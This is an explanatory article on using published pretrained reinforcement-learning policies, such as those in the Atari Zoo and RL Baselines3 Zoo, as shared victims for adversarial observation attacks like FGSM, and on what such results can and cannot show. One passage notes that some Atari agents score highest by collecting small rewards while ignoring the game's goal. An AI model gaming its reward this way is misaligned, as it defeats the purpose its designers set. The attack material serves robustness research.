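# Shared reinforcement learning baselines and pretrained policies as a testbed for robustness research

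## Trained policies, attacks on what they observe, and the case for a common victim

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and observes again. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, and such networks have learned to play video games and control simulated robots. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed on Atari games that small, deliberately chosen changes to the network's input can make a competent agent play badly.

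Researchers who study this weakness, or try to repair it, need trained agents to experiment on. Training takes time, so many of them download published agents or train new ones with published code and settings. This makes experiments less work and easier to compare. But when a downloaded agent keeps its score under some attack, readers can easily infer, without noticing, that the algorithm behind the agent or the defence around it is robust. Judging whether that inference is sound requires some terminology.

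### From reward to a trained policy

A policy is the rule that maps an agent's observations to actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy assigns each action a probability and samples from that distribution. Here the policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Once someone stops training and saves the weights, the policy is frozen, and anyone who loads those weights has the same policy.

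An episode is one playthrough of a game. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the emulator platform that much of this research uses to run Atari 2600 games, an episode starts with a reset and ends at a natural endpoint, often the loss of the last life. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, which on Atari is the game score. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less, but researchers report the undiscounted sum. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that this sum can mislead, because in some games an agent scores highest by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human player would consider the goal.

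A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the network's initial weights, the exploratory moves and the order in which training revisits old data. A training recipe (code, hyperparameters, environment version, preprocessing) plus one seed gives one training run, which produces one policy. In supervised learning the seed may matter little. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained one digit classifier with five seeds; four runs ended at 0.77% error and the fifth at 0.83%. There is less reason to expect such agreement in reinforcement learning, because the agent's early choices determine what data it sees later. Huang and colleagues noted that two policies for the same task could differ considerably internally for this reason alone.

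Three training algorithms recur in this literature. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates each action's Q-value, the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays optimally afterwards. Training draws random past steps from a memory and moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The finished policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

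A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains an actor, which assigns a probability to each action, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from the current state. Every few steps, the algorithm compares what the agent earned with the critic's estimate, then raises the probability of actions that beat the estimate and lowers the probability of those that fell short.

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, also uses an actor and a critic but reuses each batch of experience for several updates. To keep the policy from moving too far on old data, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removed the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band. The band was 0.8 to 1.2 in their best setting.

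*A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022; Shengyi Huang, not the Sandy Huang of the 2017 attack paper) showed that when PPO makes only one update per batch, its probability ratio is always 1, so clipping has no effect and both algorithms follow the same gradient. Huang and colleagues then matched the remaining settings in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, and trained both algorithms on a pole-balancing task with the same seed. After 3,000 steps the two models were identical. A study that finds PPO policies more robust than A2C policies has therefore compared two sets of settings, and further work is needed to identify which setting made the difference.

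### What an Atari policy receives

The emulator produces 60 colour frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 and stacked the last four because a single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. Most later work does the same with small variations. The network receives 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers, often rescaled to between 0 and 1.

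The agent usually chooses an action only on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. With that setting, the four stacked pictures cover 16 frames of play (*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2019). Many pipelines also merge neighbouring frames by taking the brighter value of each pixel, because the old hardware drew some objects only on every other frame. Interfering before these steps is a different attack from interfering after them.

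### Observation attacks and their budget

An observation attack tries to lower the return of the victim (the policy under attack) by changing what it observes, without changing the environment. In Pong, for example, the attack alters the image that the network receives but does not move the ball or change the scoring, so it can do damage only through the victim's actions. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues (2020) with the first formal definition of the problem, which they called the state-adversarial Markov decision process.

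*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several targets for attack besides observations: the environment, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates observation attacks from attacks on the dynamics, in which an adversary might apply forces to a robot or change its physical parameters. Tampering with rewards during training is another kind of attack, which no longer applies once the policy is frozen.

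Without a limit on the size of the change, an attack would be trivial, since the attacker could black out the screen. The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest change the attack may make, in stated units and under a stated norm (a measure of the change's size). The maximum norm limits the change to each input to epsilon. The Euclidean norm limits the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, and the L1 norm limits the sum of their absolute sizes, so an attacker may use the whole budget on a few pixels.

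The units of epsilon matter as much as the norm. An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 one level is about 0.004, and an epsilon of 0.01 is roughly two and a half levels. A change smaller than half a level disappears if the pipeline rounds back to 8 bits. An attack with a budget that small only works if the attacker can write directly to the network's floating-point input, which is a stronger assumption than the small epsilon suggests.

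Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the victim. A white-box attacker has the victim's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must use another method, such as training a substitute policy and attacking it in the hope that the perturbation transfers to the victim. Huang and colleagues distinguished a black-box attacker who knows the training algorithm and its settings, but not the initial weights, from one who does not even know the algorithm. Publishing a frozen policy gives everyone white-box access to it.

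### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest gradient attack comes from image classification. Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear function, in which each input has a fixed weight. Under a maximum-norm limit of epsilon, no input can change by more than epsilon, so the output rises most when every input moves by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then grows by epsilon times the average absolute weight times the number of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect when there are thousands of inputs.

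A network is not linear, but its gradient gives a linear approximation around any particular input. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, applies the same reasoning to that approximation:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the input, θ the weights, y the target output, J the loss (a measure of how far the network's output is from y) and η the perturbation that the attacker adds to x. Computing η takes one backward pass through the network.

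For an image, y is the correct label, but a policy's observations don't come labelled with a correct action. Huang and colleagues therefore set y to the action the policy already prefers, and the attack pushes the policy away from it. This assumes that the preferred action is sensible.

A DQN needs one more step. It picks the action with the highest Q-value, and a very small change to the input almost never alters which one is highest. The gradient of that choice is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and FGSM has no direction to follow. The remedy is to turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax,

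$$y_a = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}},$$

which changes smoothly with the input. The attacker uses it only to compute the perturbation, and the agent goes on taking the highest Q-value. With two actions, raising the loss just means shrinking the gap between their Q-values. With more than two, the softmax also settles how heavily each rival action counts, so multiplying all the Q-values by a constant can change the perturbation while leaving the agent's behaviour exactly as it was.

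Suppose a DQN's Q-value for action A is 0.02 higher than for action B, and this gap depends linearly on four inputs with weights 0.5, −1, 1 and 0.5. An attacker moves each input by an epsilon of 0.01 against the sign of its weight.

| Input | Weight on the gap | Change to the input | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.01 | −0.010 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.010 |
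| 4 | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Total | | | −0.030 |

The gap falls from 0.02 to −0.01, so the agent takes action B. Any epsilon above about 0.0067 would have changed the action. Random noise of the same size would mostly have failed. Of the sixteen ways to move four inputs up or down by 0.01, one flips the action and two produce a tie. With 28,224 inputs instead of four, and still assuming linearity, moving each input by 0.01 could close the same gap with an average absolute weight of less than 0.0001.

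The effect of an attack also depends on the norm, so epsilon alone does not fully describe an attack. Huang and colleagues scaled their budgets so that the same epsilon can be used with all three norms. By their rule, an epsilon of 0.01 moves the gap by 0.030 under the maximum norm, by about 0.032 under the Euclidean norm, and by 0.040 under the L1 norm, where the attacker spends the whole budget on one of the heavy inputs.

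FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation when the function is linear. For deep networks it is an approximation, and its quality is open to dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the image classifiers it examined were less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the method, even though the method often works.

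Flipping an agent's action does not necessarily hurt the agent. In the example, the victim's value estimates for the two actions were almost equal, so by those estimates a single flip lowers discounted return by 0.02. The attack does real harm when the estimates are wrong, when the flip falls at a critical moment, or when the attack continues for hundreds of steps. FGSM is designed to change the victim's preferred action, and it does not search for the worst-case return, which is the lowest return that any attack within the budget could force.

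### Why separate victims defeat comparison

In 2017, the paper by Huang and colleagues and *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* both applied FGSM to Pong agents trained with A3C, the asynchronous forerunner of A2C. Sharing a game, algorithm and attack is not enough to make two papers' numbers comparable if separate groups each train their own agents.

In a hypothetical example, one group's attack reduces its victim's average return from 1,000 points with no attack (the clean return) to 400, while another group's attack reduces a different victim's from 800 to 160. The victims retain 40% and 20% of their clean returns, so the second attack looks twice as strong. It may be, or the second victim may have been more fragile, and swapping the victims might reverse the order. Each experiment yields one number that depends on both the attack's strength and the victim's fragility. Playing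 more episodes would reduce the noise in that number but would not separate the two.

Running both attacks on the same frozen policy removes the difference in fragility. The weights are the same, and so is the clean return in a fixed set-up, so any remaining difference comes from the attacks, at least on that victim. A shared policy also works for testing an inference-time defence, meaning a filter or detector that can be switched on and off in front of the unchanged policy. Robust training produces a different policy, so two groups studying it can share at most the training recipe.

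Computing time is another reason to share policies, since training a single one can take a day or two. A policy zoo, a published collection of frozen policies such as the Atari Zoo, lets researchers download policies instead of each training their own. Machado and colleagues thought that authors compare scores obtained under different protocols partly because re-running other people's methods on Atari takes too much computing.

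Most studies in the field still use custom code and differ in attack settings, budgets and metrics, according to *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for testing attacks and defences. Research on image classifiers, by contrast, has had common tools for years, including RobustBench, a standard benchmark of defended models.

### From one policy to a general claim

Using a common victim makes a comparison fair, but doesn't establish whether the result applies beyond that victim. One successful attack is enough to refute the claim that every policy trained with some algorithm withstands attacks within a given budget. A claim of robustness needs more support because it generalises from one policy that withstood attack to a whole class. Authors tend to leave that step implicit, so what follows is a reconstruction of it. A result on a shared policy supports a claim about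 an algorithm or a defence only if six premises hold.

1. **Everyone runs the same policy in the same set-up.** Identical weights are not enough. Machado and colleagues point out that the original Atari emulator is fully deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. They recommend "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the agent's previous action at random. One file played with and without that option is really facing two different games.

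2. **The policy is typical of its algorithm.** A frozen policy comes from one training run with one seed. If other runs of the same recipe yield policies that break easily, the published one was a lucky draw.

3. **The attack is near the worst case.** An attacked return can only overstate the worst-case return, and how far it does may depend on the defence. In *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022), three attacks were all strong enough to disable ordinary PPO policies. Against policies trained to resist attack in Space Invaders, one of the three forced significantly lower returns than the others, so anyone who had tested with only the other two would have thought better of the defence. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, draws the general lesson that apparent robustness can depend strongly on the evaluation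 protocol, and recommends adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence they face.

4. **The score measures the harm done and not the policy's initial quality.** A policy that plays no better than chance has nothing to lose, and its retained fraction can look excellent. Mohan and colleagues met this with a weak PPO agent on a lunar-landing task, whose normalised score went up under attack; they warn readers not to take it for robustness.

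5. **The end of training is the stage that matters.** Published policies are usually finished ones, and a flat clean score suggests that nothing important is still changing. That can be wrong. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples, its error on clean validation images had levelled off while its error on attacked images had not. Their case was image classification, but nothing obvious rules out the same pattern in a policy.

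6. **The games represent the tasks in the claim.** Mohan and colleagues trained DQN agents with default settings on lunar landing and on highway driving and attacked both with FGSM. Averaged over their range of budgets, the lander kept 79% of its clean return and the driver 97%. Someone who had tested only the driver would have reported that DQN barely notices the attack.

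## What a policy zoo contains

Two laboratories can satisfy the first of these premises, that they use the same policy in the same set-up, only if they know exactly what they share. Researchers usually call shared material "baselines", but they use the word for at least five different things.

Besides training recipes and frozen policies, researchers share reference implementations, sets of checkpoints and suites of tasks. A reference implementation is code for an algorithm that programmers have checked against other versions of the same algorithm. A set of checkpoints holds the weights from several moments of one training run. A suite of tasks, such as the Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment, contains no agent.

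| What two laboratories share | What can still differ between them |
|---|---|
| Reference implementation | Hyperparameters, environment, seed, weights |
| Training recipe | Seed, and therefore the weights |
| Frozen policy | Environment version, preprocessing, the rule for picking actions |
| Set of checkpoints | As for a frozen policy, plus the choice of checkpoint |
| Suite of tasks | Everything about the agent |

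Studies of attacks and of inference-time defences both need a frozen policy and some tasks to run it on. Attackers need the training recipe only if they must train a substitute for the victim policy.

Research on robust training needs the training recipe and code, because the proper control for a defended policy is one trained with the same recipe but without the defence. A downloaded policy makes a poor control because the effects of any other change since it was trained, such as a new library version or learning rate, get attributed to the defence. Checkpoints matter for studying whether robustness rises or falls during training.

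### Dopamine and the Atari Zoo

Dopamine is a software package for reinforcement learning research that Bellemare, Castro and colleagues released in 2018. It came with the final checkpoints of Atari agents trained with several DQN variants, including Rainbow, which combines multiple improvements to DQN.

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* that some questions can't be answered with final checkpoints alone. Rainbow usually outscores DQN, so differences between their finished agents could come from the algorithm or from the quality of play. To separate the two, a researcher needs a Rainbow policy from earlier in training that plays about as well as the finished DQN. Dopamine's files were also hard to use outside their original software, and packages preprocessed images slightly differently.

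Such and colleagues built the Atari Zoo to get around these obstacles. It covers 55 games and seven algorithms. They imported DQN and Rainbow from Dopamine and trained the other five themselves:

- A2C;
- IMPALA, a distributed actor-critic method;
- Ape-X, a DQN variant that learned from 384 copies of the agent playing at once;
- evolution strategies and a genetic algorithm, which change the weights at random and favour the changes that score well.

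PPO is missing. Such and colleagues mentioned it as a possible extension, so anyone who wants a PPO victim has to look elsewhere.

Such and colleagues ran each algorithm they trained on every game at least three times, from different random initial weights, for a total of at least 825 training runs (5 algorithms × 55 games × 3 runs). All the networks take the usual four-frame Atari input and begin with the same three convolutional layers, a design from a 2015 DQN paper. After those layers, A2C and IMPALA have an extra output for the expected return, Ape-X splits into two streams, and Rainbow estimates a distribution of returns where DQN estimates an average. Hyperparameters also differ, because Such and colleagues wanted settings that suited each algorithm.

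This common design narrows the possible explanations for a difference in robustness. If an attack hurts the zoo's Ape-X agents more than its A2C agents, the reason could be the learning rate, the amount of training or the layers near the output, but not the size of the input image or the shape of the convolutional layers.

The checkpoints are the most useful part of the design for robustness research. Besides the final weights of each run, Such and colleagues released the untrained network and the weights after one, two, four, six and ten hours, after 400 million and one billion game frames, and at human-level score. Researchers can therefore compare agents at equal training time, experience or score. Ape-X, with its 384 copies, should get through many more frames in an hour than A2C with its 20, so agents trained for the same number of hours will not have the same amount of experience. Comparing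 agents at the same score removes the objection that an attack lowered one agent's score more only because that score was higher to begin with.

Not every run has every checkpoint. A2C stopped at 400 million frames, so it has none at a billion. Runs that never reached human level have no human-level checkpoint, and the Dopamine agents have only their final weights. Such and colleagues also archived the regular checkpoints they had selected from, saved every four million frames for A2C, so that they could add other selection criteria later.

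Each frozen policy also comes with a recording of 2,500 steps of play, including the raw frames, the preprocessed observations, the emulator's memory and the activity of the network's hidden layers. Such and colleagues meant this material mainly for studying what the networks have learned, although they also tried adding random noise to the observations. Researchers could also use the recording to check that they have loaded the policy correctly.

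### From OpenAI Baselines to RL Baselines3 Zoo

The Atari Zoo's A2C code derives from OpenAI Baselines, a 2017 package of reinforcement learning algorithms. Stable Baselines began as a separately developed copy of that package, and Stable-Baselines3 is its next major version, rewritten for the PyTorch machine-learning library. Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2021) report in *Stable-Baselines3* that they benchmarked their implementations against reference code and that automated tests cover 95% of the library. These checks help establish that the code works as intended, but they don't measure whether a policy trained with it can withstand an attack.

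The agents are in a companion project. Raffin described the original, *RL Baselines Zoo*, as a collection of trained agents with tuned hyperparameters for Stable Baselines. Its successor, RL Baselines3 Zoo, dates from May 2020. An early version of Stable-Baselines3's *RL Baselines3 Zoo* page also introduced the project as a collection of pre-trained agents, but in the current documentation the maintainers call it a training framework that also includes agents.

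RL Baselines3 Zoo's *Changelog* fits that change of description. Release 1.0 added more than 100 trained agents in March 2021. Agents for MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, followed in January 2022, and automatic downloads from Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning models, in August 2022. Agents for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, arrived in April 2023. Later entries, up to release 2.9.1 of 15 June 2026, cover hyperparameters, software dependencies and bugs, but no new or retrained agents.

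The software is well maintained, but most of the agents date from 2021 to 2023. The library had a release on the same day in June 2026. By contrast, Raffin uploaded the DQN agent for Pong in June 2022, and the only later change in the history of Stable-Baselines3's *dqn-PongNoFrameskip-v4* (2022) was to its description page, that October. When the maintainers moved their MuJoCo hyperparameters to version 4 of those environments in March 2024, they noted that the pre-trained agents needed updating, but no later entry records an update. In June 2026, PyPI's *RL Baselines3 Zoo* page still carried an appeal for contributors to complete the collection.

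A November 2024 copy of the repository's front page, on Ecosyste.ms' *RL Baselines3 Zoo* page, advertises more than 200 trained agents. Its tables tick just under 200 combinations of algorithm and environment, across about 50 environments, from pole balancing to simulated robot arms. A line below the last table gives 22 environment groups, but it is in the MiniGrid section and may count only that family. Forty of the agents play Atari, one for each pairing of ten games with four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a DQN variant that estimates the distribution of returns.

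Each of these agents comes from a single training run. For that reason, the maintainers warn that their table of scores is "not a quantitative benchmark". They intend it for checking the algorithms' maximal performance and finding bugs, and they also want users to have agents to download. But the project also lists benchmarking the different algorithms as a goal, so a reader who skips the warning could easily mistake the table for a ranking. Each score in the *Atari Benchmark* from SLM Lab, a rival library, is a mean over four training runs with different seeds. A researcher who attacks all 40 Atari agents in RL Baselines3 Zoo tests only one policy for each algorithm on each game.

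### Loading one agent

For example, Stable-Baselines3's repository for its Pong PPO agent, *ppo-PongNoFrameskip-v4* on Hugging Face, contains a 20-megabyte file with the weights; small text files with the training arguments, hyperparameters and environment options; a summary of the results; training metrics; and a short video.

A model's name is not enough to identify a policy. Weights & Biases' *Atari HFxSB3 Benchmark* lists PPO agents for Breakout and other games that a different account published under names that follow the same pattern. A paper should therefore give the victim policy's account and revision as well as its name.

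**Weights.** The library's `load` function builds a new agent from the file and returns it. Stable-Baselines3's *Examples* warns that the function does not update an existing agent. If a researcher creates a new PPO agent, calls `load` on it and discards the result, the agent keeps its random initial weights. The code does not crash, and any attack on that agent then targets an untrained network, which may look remarkably robust.

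**Hyperparameters.** Most of the settings on the model card, Stable-Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing PongNoFrameskip-v4*, matter only for retraining the agent. They include a batch size of 256, a learning rate that falls linearly from 0.00025, and 10 million training steps, or about 40 million frames at four frames a step. That is a tenth of the frames used to train A2C in the Atari Zoo. The Atari wrapper, the stack of four frames and the absence of normalisation still matter once the policy is frozen, because they determine the network's input.

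**Environment version.** The "NoFrameskip-v4" in a game's name identifies the version of the environment. Gymnasium, the successor to the Gym library that defined these environments, also has a version 5 of the Atari games with sticky actions, which repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of 0.25. SLM Lab's developers tell users to expect scores on version 5 to be 10 to 40% lower than on older benchmarks. That range comes from comparing benchmarks, so an agent trained on version 4 and moved to version 5 could lose more or less than that.

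**Wrappers.** A wrapper is a layer of code that alters what passes between the environment and the agent. The Atari wrapper converts frames to greyscale and shrinks them, and another wrapper stacks them. Wrappers can also change the rewards. Such and colleagues limited every reward to between −1 and 1 when they trained IMPALA. This changes the rewards in Breakout, where a brick can be worth seven, but not in Pong, where each point is worth one. The maintainers of Stable-Baselines3 recommend placing a monitoring wrapper inside all the others to record the original rewards.

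The Atari wrapper also signals the end of an episode whenever the player loses a life. Calling `reset` may then advance the game by one step without restarting it, which the maintainers documented in December 2025. Breakout gives the player five lives, so code that treats every such signal as the end of a game will report the score per life, roughly a fifth of the score per game. Attack studies are more likely than most to make this mistake because they often need a hand-written loop to insert the perturbation between the observation and the policy.

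**Normalisation statistics.** Pong needs none, since the library rescales images by default. Simulated robots are different. Their sensors report positions and speeds on very different scales, so the recipe often subtracts a running average from each input and divides by a running standard deviation:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of input i, which the wrapper gathered during training. They are stored separately from the weights. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, Stable-Baselines3's *ppo-HalfCheetah-v3* repository keeps them in a five-kilobyte file. Anyone who downloads only the weights can't normalize the inputs as they were normalized in training. If a sensor averaged 2 during training with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 2.1 should reach the network as 0.2, but without the file it arrives as 2.1.

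The normalisation statistics also set the units of the perturbation budget. An epsilon of 0.1 after normalisation corresponds to a raw change of 0.05 for a sensor whose standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.5 for a sensor whose standard deviation is 5. Two papers can both report "epsilon = 0.1" but, if their statistics differ, allow attacks that differ tenfold on one input and hardly at all on another.

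A subtler mistake is to leave the wrapper in training mode. It then keeps updating its statistics during the test, using the attacker's perturbed observations, so the mapping from raw observations to actions changes during the attack even though the weights are frozen. The mistake is easy to make. RL Baselines3 Zoo's own code let evaluation environments update these statistics until a fix recorded in its September 2022 changelog.

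PPO trains a stochastic policy, but an evaluator can also run it deterministically by always taking the most probable action. Since February 2021, the Zoo's scripts have done this by default, except on Atari, where they sample. The loading example for the Hugging Face plug-in, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, uses deterministic actions for a pole-balancing agent. Someone who adapts that example to Pong, an Atari game, will therefore test the policy deterministically, while someone who runs the Zoo's own script on the same file will sample actions.

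### When the software moves on

Some incompatibilities take time to fix but don't corrupt results, because they stop the program. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog*, release 2.3.0 of March 2024 could not load policies under an older version of PyTorch, and the developers reversed the change a month later. The normalisation file for HalfCheetah contains an object from the old Gym library. The Zoo dropped that library as a dependency in November 2023, with a note that some pre-trained agents still required it.

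Changes to default settings are more dangerous. Until release 2.3.0, DQN by default collected 50,000 steps of experience before it began to learn, which suits Atari. Since then, the default has been 100 steps. Two groups that both report "DQN with the default settings of Stable-Baselines3" may have used different settings without any sign of it in their programs' output.

Publishing the hyperparameters only partly solves this. For example, the list on the Pong agent's card omits the discount factor, so anyone who retrains the agent from the list alone gets the installed library version's default. For a robust-training study, the safe course is to record the library version and train a new undefended control alongside the defended policy, even when a suitable control can be downloaded.

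### Two laboratories with one file

Suppose two laboratories download identical copies of the PPO agent for Pong and run them with the same game version and wrappers. The only difference is that laboratory A always takes the most probable action, while laboratory B samples from the policy's action distribution. Both could plausibly measure a clean return close to the maximum of 21, because the ball is moving away from the paddle for much of a rally, when an odd move does no harm.

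Suppose both laboratories now apply the same attack, which lowers the probability the policy gives the right action on a typical frame from 90% to 60%. Laboratory A always takes the most probable action, which is still the right one, so it sees no change and reports that the attack is harmless. Laboratory B samples actions from the policy's probabilities, so its agent now picks a wrong action 40% of the time instead of 10%, and it reports that the attack is damaging.

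A reader can't correct for this by assuming that sampled policies always look more fragile, because they sometimes look less so. On frames where the policy is nearly undecided, with 55% on one action and 45% on the other, an attack that swaps these probabilities changes all of A's actions but shifts B's choices by only ten percentage points. Which laboratory measures more damage depends on how the victim's action probabilities are spread over the frames that matter, which papers rarely report.

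So premise 1 fails here even though the weights are identical and the clean returns agree. The laboratories must share every step from the emulator's screen to the chosen action, as well as the game itself.

A difference in game version distorts the results in another way. Suppose a victim scores 1,000 points on version 4 of a game and 750 on version 5. A laboratory attacks it on version 5, measures 450, and divides by the published version 4 clean return of 1,000, which gives a retained fraction of 45%. The correct figure is 450 / 750, or 60%. The missing 15 percentage points come from the change in game version.

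This failure affects only comparisons between laboratories. A laboratory can still compare two attacks within its own set-up, but that comparison may be worthless if the set-up is broken. For example, if the network's normalisation statistics are missing, the attacks are ranked against a victim policy that nobody would deploy.

Measuring the clean return first and comparing it with the published one catches crude errors, such as weights that never loaded, but it would not have caught the difference between A and B. The Atari Zoo's recordings allow a stricter test. A laboratory can pass the stored raw frames through its own preprocessing and compare the result with the stored observations, then feed the stored observations to the network and compare the hidden activity with the recording. The step at which a mismatch appears shows whether the fault is in the preprocessing or the network. RL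 Baselines3 Zoo has less published evidence to check against, since the Pong repository offers a video and a 137-byte results file. Neither collection's files can establish how another laboratory picked its actions, so papers have to state that.

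## Algorithm, implementation and single training run

Even if the two laboratories settle all of this and agree exactly on how much of its return the Pong agent keeps under attack, they have measured only one policy file. To conclude anything about PPO, they need premise 2, that the policy is typical of its algorithm.

An algorithm is a learning rule, such as PPO's limit on how far an update should move an action's probability. An implementation is a program that carries out the rule, and its programmer must decide many details that the original paper left open. Researchers use the name "PPO" for the algorithm, an implementation, a training recipe and a single training run, so they can easily measure one and report the result as if it were about another.

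| Claim | What the experiment has to vary |
|---|---|
| This file keeps 60% of its return under this attack | Episodes |
| Policies trained with this recipe keep about 60% | Episodes and training runs |
| Policies trained with this implementation keep about 60% | Episodes, training runs and settings |
| Policies trained with this algorithm keep about 60% | Episodes, training runs, settings and implementations |

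### One constant in the optimiser

While writing Stable-Baselines3, Raffin and colleagues found that one constant in A2C's optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights, made a big difference to how well the agent learned. The constant was 0.00001 in one version and 0.0000001 in the other, while the code, hardware and other hyperparameters were the same.

Programmers call this constant epsilon, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. Its job is to prevent division by zero. In a common type of optimiser, each weight changes by roughly

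$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where α is the learning rate, g is the gradient for that weight and v is a running average of its square. If a weight's gradient stays around 0.01, the fraction is close to 1 with either value of ε. But if it stays around 0.000001, the fraction is about 0.09 with the larger constant and 0.91 with the smaller one, so the weight moves ten times as far at each step. This arithmetic isn't a diagnosis of what happened in their A2C runs, but it shows how a number that looks like a technicality can change what a network learns.

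To check their code, Raffin and colleagues compared its learning curves, which plot return against training time, with those of older programs. They compared A2C with the previous version of Stable Baselines on pole balancing, and made similar comparisons on Breakout and a simulated running robot. For two robot-control algorithms, TD3 and SAC, they inserted Stable-Baselines3's callbacks (functions that run during training, for example to evaluate the agent) into the original programs and ran both implementations with the same hyperparameters. Through these comparisons they noticed that RMSProp, a widely used optimiser, works differently in PyTorch and TensorFlow, so they wrote their own version. The final curves matched closely.

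Matching learning curves for clean return are good evidence that two implementations produce agents that play equally well, but the resulting policies could still differ in fragility.

### Three programs called TRPO

Henderson, Islam and colleagues reported such differences in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), which compared several implementations of TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far each update can move the policy. They did five training runs with each implementation on two simulated robots, for two million steps per run. The returns below, with standard errors, are for policy networks of the same size.

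| TRPO program | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| The inventors' 2015 code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| Another group's 2016 code | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines, 2017 | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

OpenAI Baselines has the highest average on Hopper and by far the lowest on HalfCheetah. An attack on "a TRPO policy" on HalfCheetah could therefore have targeted a competent policy or one that had barely learned to run, depending on which implementation trained it.

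In a later study, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) examined why PPO tends to outperform TRPO. According to *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024), they found evidence that the main reason might be a set of seemingly irrelevant optimisations in PPO's code rather than the algorithm itself. Raffin and colleagues cite the same study for the broader point that implementation details often matter more than the choice of algorithm. They add that a new algorithm looks better than it is when its competitor is poorly implemented. A defence also looks better than it is when the undefended control is poorly implemented.

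### Are PPO implementations interchangeable?

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough recent test in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They found 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 whose experiments relied on different implementations of an algorithm being equivalent. They then trained PPO implementations from five popular libraries on 56 Atari games with the same hyperparameters, running each implementation five times on each game, for a total of 1,400 training runs.

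Half of the runs with Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines scored higher than a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of runs with the other two libraries, RLlib and Tianshou. Agents from at least one of these groups are therefore not typical of PPO.

The three stronger implementations were about equal overall but differed significantly in nine games. Some of those differences may be false positives, since 56 tests at the 5% level would produce about three by chance alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence levels are misleading when a study makes so many comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With this correction, only the differences in Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull remain significant.

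OpenAI Baselines agents averaged about 2.1 million points in Atlantis, against 0.9 million for each of the other two libraries, because of a difference in episode limits rather than in the PPO code. The other two libraries ended every episode after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, while OpenAI Baselines used an older version of the game software that allowed longer episodes. When Hundal and colleagues imposed the same limit on all three, the Baselines average fell to 0.85 million, and the significant differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis disappeared.

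They also tested two differences in how the programs handle gradients, and neither explained the gaps. In Chopper Command, the Baselines agents still scored around 900 after the fix, while the others scored 5,500 or more. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL later pointed to two further inconsistencies, in how time limits are handled and in a clipping step, which might explain the games that still differed. Tianshou's poor scores first seemed to show that its whole implementation was faulty, but its developers traced them to a misleading code example in their repository.

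Different code for the same algorithm can also change a paper's conclusions. Hundal and colleagues repeated three experiments from a 2017 study of DDPG, another robot-control algorithm, using Stable-Baselines3's version. The original study had found a best network size, reward scale and batch size, but they reproduced only the batch-size result. The favoured network tied with a smaller one, and the reward scale made no clear difference.

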